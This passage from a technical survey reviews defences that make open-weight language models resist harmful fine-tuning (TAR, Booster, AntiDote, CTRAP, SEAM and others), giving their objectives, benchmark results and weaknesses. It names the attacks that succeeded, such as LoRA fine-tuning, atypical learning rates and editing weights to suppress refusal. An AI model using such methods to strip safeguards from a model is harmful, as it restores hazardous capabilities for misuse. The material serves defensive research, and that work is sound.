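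Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the held-out hazardous text, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard has survived. The weight $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ is 1, and $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ is 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security. Training on hazardous knowledge runs for 750 outer steps.

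The expectation in this formula averages over the simulated attacks, but the attacker in the leader-follower game chooses the most effective attack. TAR can therefore make good progress on its objective while leaving one attack that works well.

The loss that protects general ability has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{\text{safe}}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

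where $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the weights at the end of the first phase. The first part rewards good predictions on harmless text. The second penalises any drift in the model's hidden states on that text. Two models can make similar predictions from quite different hidden states, so this is a tighter constraint than prediction loss alone. Tamirisa and colleagues found in practice that it helped to preserve general ability.

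### Many attacks from one path

Like MLAC, TAR trains the model against attacks of many lengths. Simulating separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps in total. TAR instead runs one 64-step attack and treats the weights after every fourth step as the result of a separate attack, which gives 16 attacks. The idea comes from snapshot ensembles, a technique for saving several usable models from one training run. But the 16 attacks share their data and early steps, so they are much less varied than 16 independent attacks would be.

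TAR also uses the first-order approximation. To save more memory, it processes one point at a time, adding each gradient to a running total, and moves the outer loop's optimiser off the graphics processors while an attack runs. Even so, Tamirisa and colleagues needed eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each for a model of 8 billion parameters. With one attack path per outer step, 750 outer steps involve 48,000 steps of simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation required for larger models as a limitation.

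### Why the defender maximises entropy

In MLAC, Henderson and colleagues had the defender maximise the attacker's loss. For a language model, that loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with maximising it. It made training unstable, a problem that SOPHON's replacement losses were designed to avoid. Also, even with a cap on the loss, the defender learned to make it very high for the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which it fell and stayed low, so a real attacker would only have to keep training past those steps.

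They replaced it with the entropy of the model's predictions. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log p_i \;\le\; \log V$$

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. The correct token then has a probability of 1 in 128,256, so the attacker's cross-entropy is also 11.76. If the defender can hold the entropy at its maximum throughout the attack, the attacker's loss stays at 11.76. By the end of TAR training, the defender roughly achieved this across all 64 simulated steps.

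According to the paper, a defender should keep the attacker's loss flat at a high value, because the attacker can still reduce a loss that only starts high. The gradients may explain why entropy does this better than cross-entropy. Late in an attack, the model might give the correct token a probability of 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other tokens. The model computes each probability from a score, and the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct token's score has a size of $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. The gradient of entropy with respect to the same score is about 16 times larger, at 0.16.

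Early in the attack, when the correct token has a probability of only 0.01, the cross-entropy gradient is 0.99. If the defender averages cross-entropy gradients along the attack's path, most of the average therefore comes from points where the attack is still failing, and almost nothing comes from points where it has succeeded. Capping the loss at 11.76 does little to correct this, because the cap applies only when the correct token's probability is below 1 in 128,256. The entropy gradient, by contrast, shrinks to zero as the predictions become uniform, so the defender's updates concentrate on the points where the attack is still working.

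Entropy also avoids the flipped labels that MLAC had to guard against, because a uniform prediction contains no information about the right answer.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the effect with a 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model. Entropy stayed near its maximum for about the first 200 steps, roughly three times the length of the simulated attacks, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. They ran the same attack on a model defended with LLMU, an unlearning method that does not simulate an attacker, and in fewer than 20 steps the loss fell to the range in which hazardous knowledge usually returns. When they repeated the attack on the TAR model with the data in different orders, the results were consistent only for the first 500 steps, and the revised tests use attacks of that length.

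### A preference loss for refusals

Entropy would be a poor goal for refusals, because the developer wants the attacked model to produce a clear refusal and not random tokens. TAR uses a loss from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method usually known as DPO. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. The difference between their logarithms is

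$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences from the reference model. If the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ exactly as much as the reference does, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and it falls as the preference for $y_w$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

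In TAR, $y_w$ is a refusal, $y_l$ is a harmful answer, and the reference model is the model before TAR. The simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 64 steps. The defender computes the DPO loss on the attacked copy, then updates the original weights so that the next attacked copy will still prefer the refusal. This version runs for only 100 outer steps, with $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ set to 0.1. By the end of training, the attacked copies preferred the refusal in nearly every pair throughout the simulated attack.

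### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the three WMDP subjects. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each. They ran each attack three times, for 500 steps each time. The attacks varied in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, and whether they updated all the weights or used LoRA. LLMU, included here for comparison, had the lowest average accuracy after attacks among the four defences that didn't simulate an attacker.

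| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| LLMU, average after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| MMLU accuracy, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| MMLU accuracy, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

On average, attacks recovered much less from TAR than from the other defences. The chemical result is no better than guessing, although that subject has the fewest questions and the undefended model did not do well on it either.

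TAR lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. This is a large loss for a general-use model, and it probably understates the damage because the MMLU figures leave out subjects related to the restricted one. A biologist using the biosecurity model could see a larger drop in performance than the reported figures show.

Accuracy also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. It ended at 30% or below in 18 of the 26 biosecurity attacks. Two of these used hazardous biology text from a source that TAR had not trained on, so the defence generalised to some new data. In the other eight attacks, accuracy reached between 43% and 68%. The two LoRA attacks reached 68% and 62%, and two attacks with a lower learning rate than the simulated ones reached 60% and 61%. Two attacks with a learning rate that periodically jumps back up reached 53% and 52%, and two with an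 unfamiliar optimiser reached 43% and 44%.

An attacker who tried all 26 attacks would keep the best result, a biosecurity score of 68%, which is within 3 points of the undefended model. The average of 35.2% is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. TAR did better in the other two subjects, where the most effective attacks reached 38% for chemical security and 36% for cybersecurity.

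The LoRA result is particularly awkward because the defence was weakest against an attack that needs less memory than the ones simulated in training, which all updated every weight. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is sensitive to which attacks it trains against, naming LoRA-style methods and unfamiliar learning rates.

### Results on refusals

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks, each making ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that includes prompts designed to get around refusals. They measured ordinary usefulness with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades multi-turn conversations out of 10.

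| | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before fine-tuning | 14.7% | 31.4% |
| Average attack success rate after fine-tuning | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| MT-Bench score before fine-tuning | 8.1 | 6.3 |

After an attack, the defended model still fulfilled almost two-thirds of the harmful requests, a rate 8.6 points lower than the original model's. Before any attack, it fulfilled about twice as many as the original, a rate 16.7 points higher. It also scored 1.8 points lower on MT-Bench. This trade-off is hard to justify unless nearly all misuse comes from fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritise the rate before attacks, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

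Three other defences did worse after the attacks, with attack success rates from 74.5% to 84.8%, although two of them used different base models. Representation rerouting was the strongest of the three before fine-tuning, but its attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 84.8%, so resistance to clever prompts evidently did not predict resistance to fine-tuning.

The weak result is surprising because during training the attacked copies almost always ranked refusals above harmful answers. Differences between the attacks may partly explain it, since the test attacks used different data and ran for 170 to 340 steps, several times longer than the simulated ones. The DPO loss also compares one refusal with one harmful answer, and a model can learn to rank that pair correctly but still give a different harmful answer. None of the five test attacks used LoRA, so the refusal results don't cover the kind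 of attack that worked best against the biosecurity model.

### What each part contributes

Tamirisa and colleagues retrained the biosecurity model with one part removed or changed at a time.

| Version | MMLU | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
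| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$ (full TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The simulated attacks account for nearly all of the resistance. A model trained with them but without random mapping averaged 35.5% accuracy on hazardous questions after attacks, almost the same as full TAR. It scored 47.3% before any attack, so attacking it lowered its accuracy. This happened because the tamper-resistance loss applies only to attacked weights and doesn't directly limit hazardous knowledge in the published model. Random mapping provides that limit but lowers the MMLU score by 7.8 points.

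The weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ controls the trade-off between resistance and general ability, and raising it brings sharply diminishing returns. Compared with no defence, a weight of 1 lowered the MMLU score by 4.8 points and accuracy after attacks by 30.6 points. Raising the weight to 4 lowered the MMLU score by another 7.8 points, but accuracy after attacks by only another 4.7. If they used the method, many developers would prefer the lower weight.

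### MLAC and SOPHON on a language model

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC and SOPHON for models that generate text, which neither method was designed for. Their version of MLAC trains the defender to maximise the attacker's cross-entropy. Training diverged under various settings, so they capped the loss at 11.76. The resulting models scored between 36.0% and 49.1% on MMLU, well below TAR's scores. After attacks, accuracy on the hazardous questions averaged 50.6% for biosecurity, 33.6% for chemical security and 35.1% for cybersecurity.

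The TAR paper's version of SOPHON keeps the alternating updates and inverse cross-entropy loss that Deng and colleagues used for image classifiers. After attacks it averaged 28.3% on biosecurity, where lower is better, compared with 35.2% for TAR. However, it scored only 27.2% on MMLU before any attack, barely better than guessing. The capability floor is meant to exclude this kind of solution, in which a model does badly on harmful questions because it does badly on everything.

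The comparison is useful evidence that negating the attacker's loss works poorly on a large language model. It is weaker evidence of how well MLAC or SOPHON might work on such a model with more development, because the team that adapted them was also proposing a competing method.

### Patching a known weakness

Some of the 26 biosecurity attacks were in the test set because they had broken earlier versions of TAR, including one that mixes hazardous and harmless text. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR without simulating this kind of attack, 500-step versions of the attack restored accuracy to 58.7%. After they added a 64-step version to the simulated attacks, that accuracy fell to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%.

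The simulated attack was shorter than the test attack and presented the two kinds of text in a different order, so the defence had generalised beyond the exact attack used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues take this to suggest that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses, including vulnerability to LoRA fine-tuning. They did not test this for LoRA, and even if one attack is easy to defend against, defending against many at once may further reduce the model's general ability.

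The test also shows how much the main result depends on the developer anticipating attacks. Leaving out one type of attack raised the average by almost 10 points, and the developer has to find such gaps before publishing the weights. Because the team used some of the same attacks to improve the method and to evaluate it, the average probably overstates how well the method resists attacks that nobody on the team had thought of.

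### Fine-tuning by honest users

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of their TAR models on economics texts to check that honest users could still adapt a defended model. The biosecurity model's accuracy on MMLU's economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical security model improved from 58.6% to 62.8% on economics and fell slightly on the hazardous questions, from 28.4% to 27.5%.

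So TAR models can still learn an unrelated subject. But the test used the same low learning rate as the two attacks that recovered about 60% on biosecurity, and TAR had simulated only higher rates. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether honest users could fine-tune as successfully at the rates where the defence is strongest.

Users whose data overlaps with the restricted subject face a more serious problem. Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, the model's general ability was low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. But it means that a score near 25% on hazardous questions doesn't show that the model lost only hazardous knowledge, since a model that has stopped working will guess on harmless questions too.

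The loss of general ability also means that an honest user could damage the model by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that benign users must keep material from the forget set out of their training data. For the biosecurity model, that set includes ordinary text on cell biology, so a biology laboratory would be especially at risk. TAR's objective does not prevent this, because the retain loss applies only to the unattacked weights. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that later work aim to preserve general ability after an attack. This would reduce the harm to honest users, but it would also leave a successful attacker with a more useful model.

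## What else can the defender demand of the model after the simulated attack?

TAR rewards a model for being as uncertain as possible about hazardous text after an attack, or for still preferring refusals. A defender could demand other things of the attacked model. Zloczower and colleagues give a general form for defences that simulate an attacker:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})$$

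Here $D_{\text{harm}}$ is a set of harmful examples, $\theta'$ are the weights after the simulated attack, and $R$ is a penalty computed on those weights. The alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the published model safe and useful. It is the sum of a loss for failing to refuse harmful requests and a loss for answering ordinary requests poorly.

The defender chooses $R$ according to how the attack should fail. If $R$ is low when the attacked model still refuses, or has learned little from the harmful data, the defence blocks harmful learning, which Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. If $R$ is low when the attacked model has lost its general ability, the result is self-destruction. The simulated attack can be the same in both cases. Booster and CTRAP, both described below, each simulate a single training step on harmful data, but Booster penalises the model for learning from that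 step, while CTRAP trains it to lose its general ability afterwards.

### Four ways to represent the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, into four loss templates:

| Template | What the defender trains for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Alignment survives any small change to the weights or activations | Vaccine, LoX |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text carry little usable information | RepNoise |
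| Look-ahead | The model has a chosen property after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Getting better at harmful tasks makes the model worse at ordinary ones | SEAM, SDD |

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text. In the robust-basin template, the defender minimises the alignment loss under the worst change $\delta$ from a limited set $\Delta$:

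$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

This change may not resemble any that fine-tuning on harmful data would produce. A look-ahead defence accounts for fewer changes, but they are ones an attack would make.

Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the robust-basin template in their table but describe it as a look-ahead defence in their text. Look-ahead is the better description, because AntiDote trains against weight changes that an attacker computes afresh for the current model. Those changes are limited, which may explain the table's classification.

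### Booster and Antibody: slowing harmful learning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, penalise the progress that an attacker makes in one step. Writing $g = \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$ for the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)\right]$$

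The term in brackets is the fall in harmful loss after a step of length $\alpha$ in the attacker's preferred direction. Booster penalises this fall, whereas MLAC tries to keep the harmful loss itself high. Suppose one step lowers the harmful loss of model A from 3.0 to 2.6, and that of model B from 2.0 to 1.95. Model A does better under MLAC's objective because its loss is higher after the attack, but model B does better under Booster's penalty because its loss fell by only 0.05, compared with 0.4 for A.

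For small $\alpha$, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\lVert g\rVert$, so Booster flattens the harmful loss around the published weights. An attacker who starts there gets a weak gradient, which slows plain gradient descent, but Adam's rescaled steps can cancel much of the effect. The penalty also doesn't constrain how steep the loss becomes farther from those weights.

Huang and colleagues use the first-order approximation, which loses much less accuracy here than in a long simulated attack. The simulated step has a fixed length, so changing $\theta$ can change only its direction, and a slight turn away from the steepest direction hardly affects how far the loss falls. The approximation therefore drops a term of order $\alpha^2$ and keeps a part of order $\alpha$. Each update needs only three gradients, one of the alignment loss and two of the harmful loss, taken before and after the simulated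 step.

Booster was designed for a company that fine-tunes its own model on data that customers upload. The attacker hides harmful examples among ordinary ones, but the company chooses the optimiser and the number of steps. Huang and colleagues report that, in this setting, Booster cut average harmful scores by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine and 20.08% compared with RepNoise. Someone who downloads the weights has far more freedom, so these figures are weak evidence of how well Booster would protect an open-weight model.

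Booster's penalty limits how fast the model learns from harmful data, but does not specify what the model should say afterwards. Antibody, a 2026 method that Zloczower and colleagues describe, uses a similar penalty but adds a requirement that the model still give a generic refusal after the simulated step. The full version also reweights the training examples while a customer fine-tunes the model, but only the part applied before release can protect an open-weight model.

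### AntiDote: an attacker that learns

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, replace the simulated fine-tuning run with a second neural network that generates the attack. The network outputs LoRA matrices, which act as a removable patch on the defended model. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Run the defended model on a harmful prompt and record its activations in the layers to be attacked.
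2. Feed the activations to the attacker network, which generates a pair of LoRA matrices for each of those layers.
3. Add the matrices to the model, producing temporarily compromised weights $\theta_{\text{adv}}$.
4. On the attacker's turn, update the attacker network so that the compromised model prefers the harmful answer to the safe one.
5. On the defender's turn, freeze the attacker network and update the defended model so that it prefers the safe answer even with the patch in place.
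6. Remove the patch and train the clean model on ordinary tasks, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions.

For a prompt $x$ with a safe answer $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$, the defender minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(y_s \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(y_h \mid x)\big)$$

and the attacker minimises the same expression with the two answers swapped. This is the DPO loss without the reference model. The defender also trains only a set of LoRA matrices, which saves memory. Sanyal and colleagues used three graphics processors for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

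A learned attacker has a theoretical advantage over a sampled one. TAR minimises the average damage over a fixed list of simulated attacks, while AntiDote's attacker network searches for the patch that does the most damage, which is closer to the best reply in the leader-follower game. Generating a patch takes one pass through the network instead of 64 training steps. The network is also differentiable, so the defender can account for how a change in its own weights would change the patch. TAR's first-order approximation leaves this effect out.

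The drawback is that the attacker network is only a stand-in for fine-tuning. It is stronger than a real attacker in one way, because it can tailor a new patch to every prompt, whereas fine-tuning normally produces one set of weights for all prompts. But it can make only low-rank changes to selected layers, and if its own training stalls, the defender will learn to resist a weak attacker. TAR, by contrast, runs real fine-tuning, so a real attacker could carry out any of the attacks it trains against.

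Sanyal and colleagues define an attacker with no fixed method or budget, but their main test uses one kind of attack. They fine-tuned ten models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on data that was 20% harmful and 80% benign. A classifier then measured the share of unsafe answers. Averaged over the ten models, the share was 38.6% with ordinary safety training, 29.0% with TAR, 9.6% with Booster and 7.4% with AntiDote. On the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, it was 9.8% with AntiDote and 13.5% with Booster. Booster did slightly better on one model, Aya-8B, with 9.6% unsafe answers against AntiDote's 9.8%.

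In this test, a learned attacker improved on Booster's single simulated step by only about two percentage points. The main paper does not specify whether the attack updated every weight or used LoRA. The difference matters because AntiDote trains only against LoRA patches, and TAR's results show that a defence can work against one and fail against the other.

Sanyal and colleagues ran 52 other attacks, many of them cleverly worded prompts. AntiDote did well against most, but Booster and TAR did slightly better against prompts that surround a harmful request with harmless instructions. The researchers suggest that such prompts make the model's activations look normal, which would hide the attack from a defence trained against an attacker that reads activations.

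### CTRAP: collapse after one harmful step

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability to learn. Yi and colleagues argue that blocking harmful learning is the wrong goal, because a model that keeps this general ability can relearn whatever the defender has removed. They defended Llama-2-7B models with two methods meant to remove harmful knowledge, then fine-tuned them on 500 harmful examples. The models resisted at first, but after about 400 steps they were roughly as harmful as an undefended one.

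It simulates one harmful step and then applies a collapse loss to ordinary dialogue:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(e \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta')\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $e$ is a fixed token, the word "error". The collapse loss is lowest when the model predicts "error" at every position, whatever the conversation is about. The alignment loss keeps the published model from doing this. The defender wants a model that works normally but collapses after one step of harmful fine-tuning.

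In their main test, Yi and colleagues attacked Gemma2-9B with LoRA, using 100 to 500 harmful examples and 20 passes through the data. Like Huang and colleagues, they assume a company runs the fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of responses that a classifier labeled harmful.

| Harmful examples | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 | 39.4 |
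| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 5.2 |

The best competing defence averaged 32.0%. CTRAP also did well on Qwen2-7B, averaging 1.5% compared with 22.4% for ordinary safety training. It did less well on Llama2-7B, averaging 10.4% compared with 34.2%. For honest users who fine-tuned on benign data, average accuracy over the three models was unchanged on mathematics problems and 0.7 points lower on classifying news articles.

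In the table, the harmful score rose from 2.5% with 300 examples to 11.3% with 500. This trend is less encouraging, because Yi and colleagues expect the collapse to deepen as harmful training continues, so the largest attacks should produce the least usable models. The scores also do not show whether a harmless response came from a refusal or from a broken model. One sample answer does show a collapse, starting normally and then repeating "error" until it ends.

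CTRAP is also sensitive to the size of the simulated step, $\alpha$. In a smaller test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2% with $\alpha = 0.1$, but 12.2% with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 10.5% with $\alpha = 1$. A developer has to choose the size before release, and Yi and colleagues think that steps of the wrong size simulate harmful fine-tuning poorly.

### SEAM: making harmful and benign gradients oppose each other

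CTRAP takes a harmful step and examines the result. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, only approximates the effect of such a step. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss $L_b$ on benign ones. If an attacker takes a small step $-\eta g_h$, the benign loss becomes approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_h) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_h\cdot g_b$$

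When the two gradients point in similar directions, $g_h \cdot g_b$ is positive and the attack also improves the model's ordinary answers. When they point in opposing directions, it is negative and the attack makes those answers worse. SEAM therefore minimises the cosine of the angle between them:

$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, so the gradients can be strongly opposed while each attack step does little damage. A short attack might then succeed before the damage adds up. To make the attack longer, Wang and colleagues add an unlearning loss $L_{\text{ul}}$, which raises the model's loss on harmful answers. They take its logarithm so that it does not overwhelm the rest of training. A third loss, $L_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts. The full objective is

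$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. None of the three terms directly rewards good answers to ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal loss preserved general ability better than training on benign examples did, and that removing it left the model close to guessing.

Minimising $L_{\text{sd}}$ is difficult because its gradient depends on how $g_h$ and $g_b$ change with the weights, which requires their Hessians $\mathbf{H}_h$ and $\mathbf{H}_b$. Write $\bar g_h$ and $\bar g_b$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ for their cosine. Then

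$$\nabla L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{\mathbf{H}_h\,\delta_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{\mathbf{H}_b\,\delta_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}, \qquad \delta_h = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_h, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_h - c\,\bar g_b$$

 The Hessians are far too large to compute, but the formula needs only their products with $\delta_h$ and $\delta_b$. Wang and colleagues estimate each product by moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ and measuring how the gradient changes:

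$$\mathbf{H}_h\,\delta_h \approx \frac{g_h(\theta+\epsilon\,\delta_h) - g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

The same calculation with $g_b$ and $\delta_b$ gives the other product, so the whole estimate takes four gradient computations. Unlike TAR's first-order approximation, it keeps curvature information. Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, but a very small $\epsilon$ causes rounding problems. They used $\epsilon = 0.001$. Values of 0.000001, or 0.01 and above, either damaged the published model or weakened the self-destruction.

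Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the weights and can choose the optimiser and learning rate. In their main test, they attacked Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. They measured harmfulness by a classifier's average score, and general ability by average accuracy on four question sets, including MMLU. They averaged the post-attack results over 20 runs.

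| Learning rate of attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the lowest learning rate, SEAM mostly blocks harmful learning and the model stays useful. At the two highest rates, the model's accuracy falls to about chance and it answers in disconnected words. The opposed gradients cause this collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut $\beta$ to 0.0001, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 produced a harmfulness score of 67.5 and left the model's ability at 47.3.

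Results on newer models were more mixed. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. None of their attacks compromised Llama-2-7B in a broader set of fine-tuning settings. But one attack on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with ability at 40.4, and one on an 8-billion-parameter version reached 12.6 with ability at 35.5. Both count as compromised, although the same attacks brought the undefended models to a harmfulness of about 78.

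SEAM seems to cause honest users fewer problems than TAR does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a defended model on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, and its general ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4. This check is useful because a defence that reacts to harmful training could also react to legitimate training on related subjects.

### SDD: unrelated answers to harmful prompts

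*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) aims for self-destruction without simulating an attack or comparing gradients. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent, high-quality text about something else. A request for help with a crime might produce a good answer to a question about gardening. An attacker then has to train the model out of giving these answers, which is meant to also damage its ability to follow instructions.

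This makes SDD simpler to train than CTRAP or SEAM, but it links harmful learning to general damage less directly. CTRAP penalises a model that still works after a harmful step, and SEAM penalises gradients that would let the model improve at both harmful and harmless tasks. SDD relies on the model using the same internal mechanisms for its unrelated answers and its ordinary ones. If the model learns the unrelated answers as a special case for harmful prompts, an attacker may be able to remove them without damaging the model's other abilities.

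### Can an attacker keep the model useful?

An attacker's obvious response to a self-destructing model is to mix benign data into the training, so that it repairs the damage as it occurs. SEAM's geometry does not rule this out, because some small steps improve both the harmful and benign losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Wang and colleagues report angles of more than 90 degrees in a two-dimensional projection of the gradients. Such angles are enough for training on harmful data alone to damage the model, but they do not show that every mixture of harmful and benign data would.

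They tested this response in two ways on Llama-2-7B. In one test, they mixed harmful examples into a benign instruction dataset. With 20% harmful data, harmfulness reached 76.6 in the undefended model but only 9.5 in the SEAM model. The SEAM model's ability was 50.8, almost the same as before the attack. The benign data had prevented the self-destructive collapse, and the attack failed because the model learned little harmful behaviour.

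In the other test, they kept the harmful dataset and added a separate loss for benign tasks. As they raised the weight on that loss from 0 to 0.2, ability recovered only from 42.7 to 44.6, while harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4. The attacker gained little, but harmfulness was still rising at the largest weight tested. Wang and colleagues leave to future work attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving general ability. Such attacks would test the self-destruction argument most directly.

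Yi and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a dataset for judging whether film reviews are positive. When 5% to 25% of the data was harmful, CTRAP's harmful score on Gemma2-9B averaged 2.1%, compared with 16.2% for ordinary safety training. This is good evidence that CTRAP resists small amounts of hidden harmful data, but weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to preserve general ability, since such an attacker would choose more varied benign data. The order of the data can matter too. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, a Booster model fulfilled 63.5% of harmful requests after benign training followed by harmful training, compared with 44.5% for a model with ordinary safety training.

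Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a SEAM model that had already collapsed. They trained it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, using benign data, harmful data or an equal mixture. Its ability score started at 24.5 and never rose above 25.8, compared with 51.6 for the original Llama model. The damage appears hard to reverse, but an attacker who has kept the downloaded file can start again from it and loses only one training run.

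Slower training did not prevent the collapse in Wang and colleagues' tests. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the model still had an ability score of 39.2 after 12,500 steps, with harmfulness at 9.9. After 50,000 steps, ability had fallen to 25.7 and harmfulness to zero.

An attack that directly edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing was far more successful than fine-tuning. SEAM's defense depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient, which this attack never does. Its success rate was 99% on the original Llama-2-7B and 98% on the SEAM model. Wang and colleagues then trained the SEAM model on 500 longer and more varied refusals, which spread the refusal signal more widely, and the rate fell to 36%.

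## Did the defences hold when others changed the attack?

Most of the results so far come from tests that developers designed and ran on their own defences. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), Qi and colleagues attacked the released models of two defences, TAR and RepNoise. They chose these two because the developers of both had stated which attacks their defence was meant to resist and what would count as a failure.

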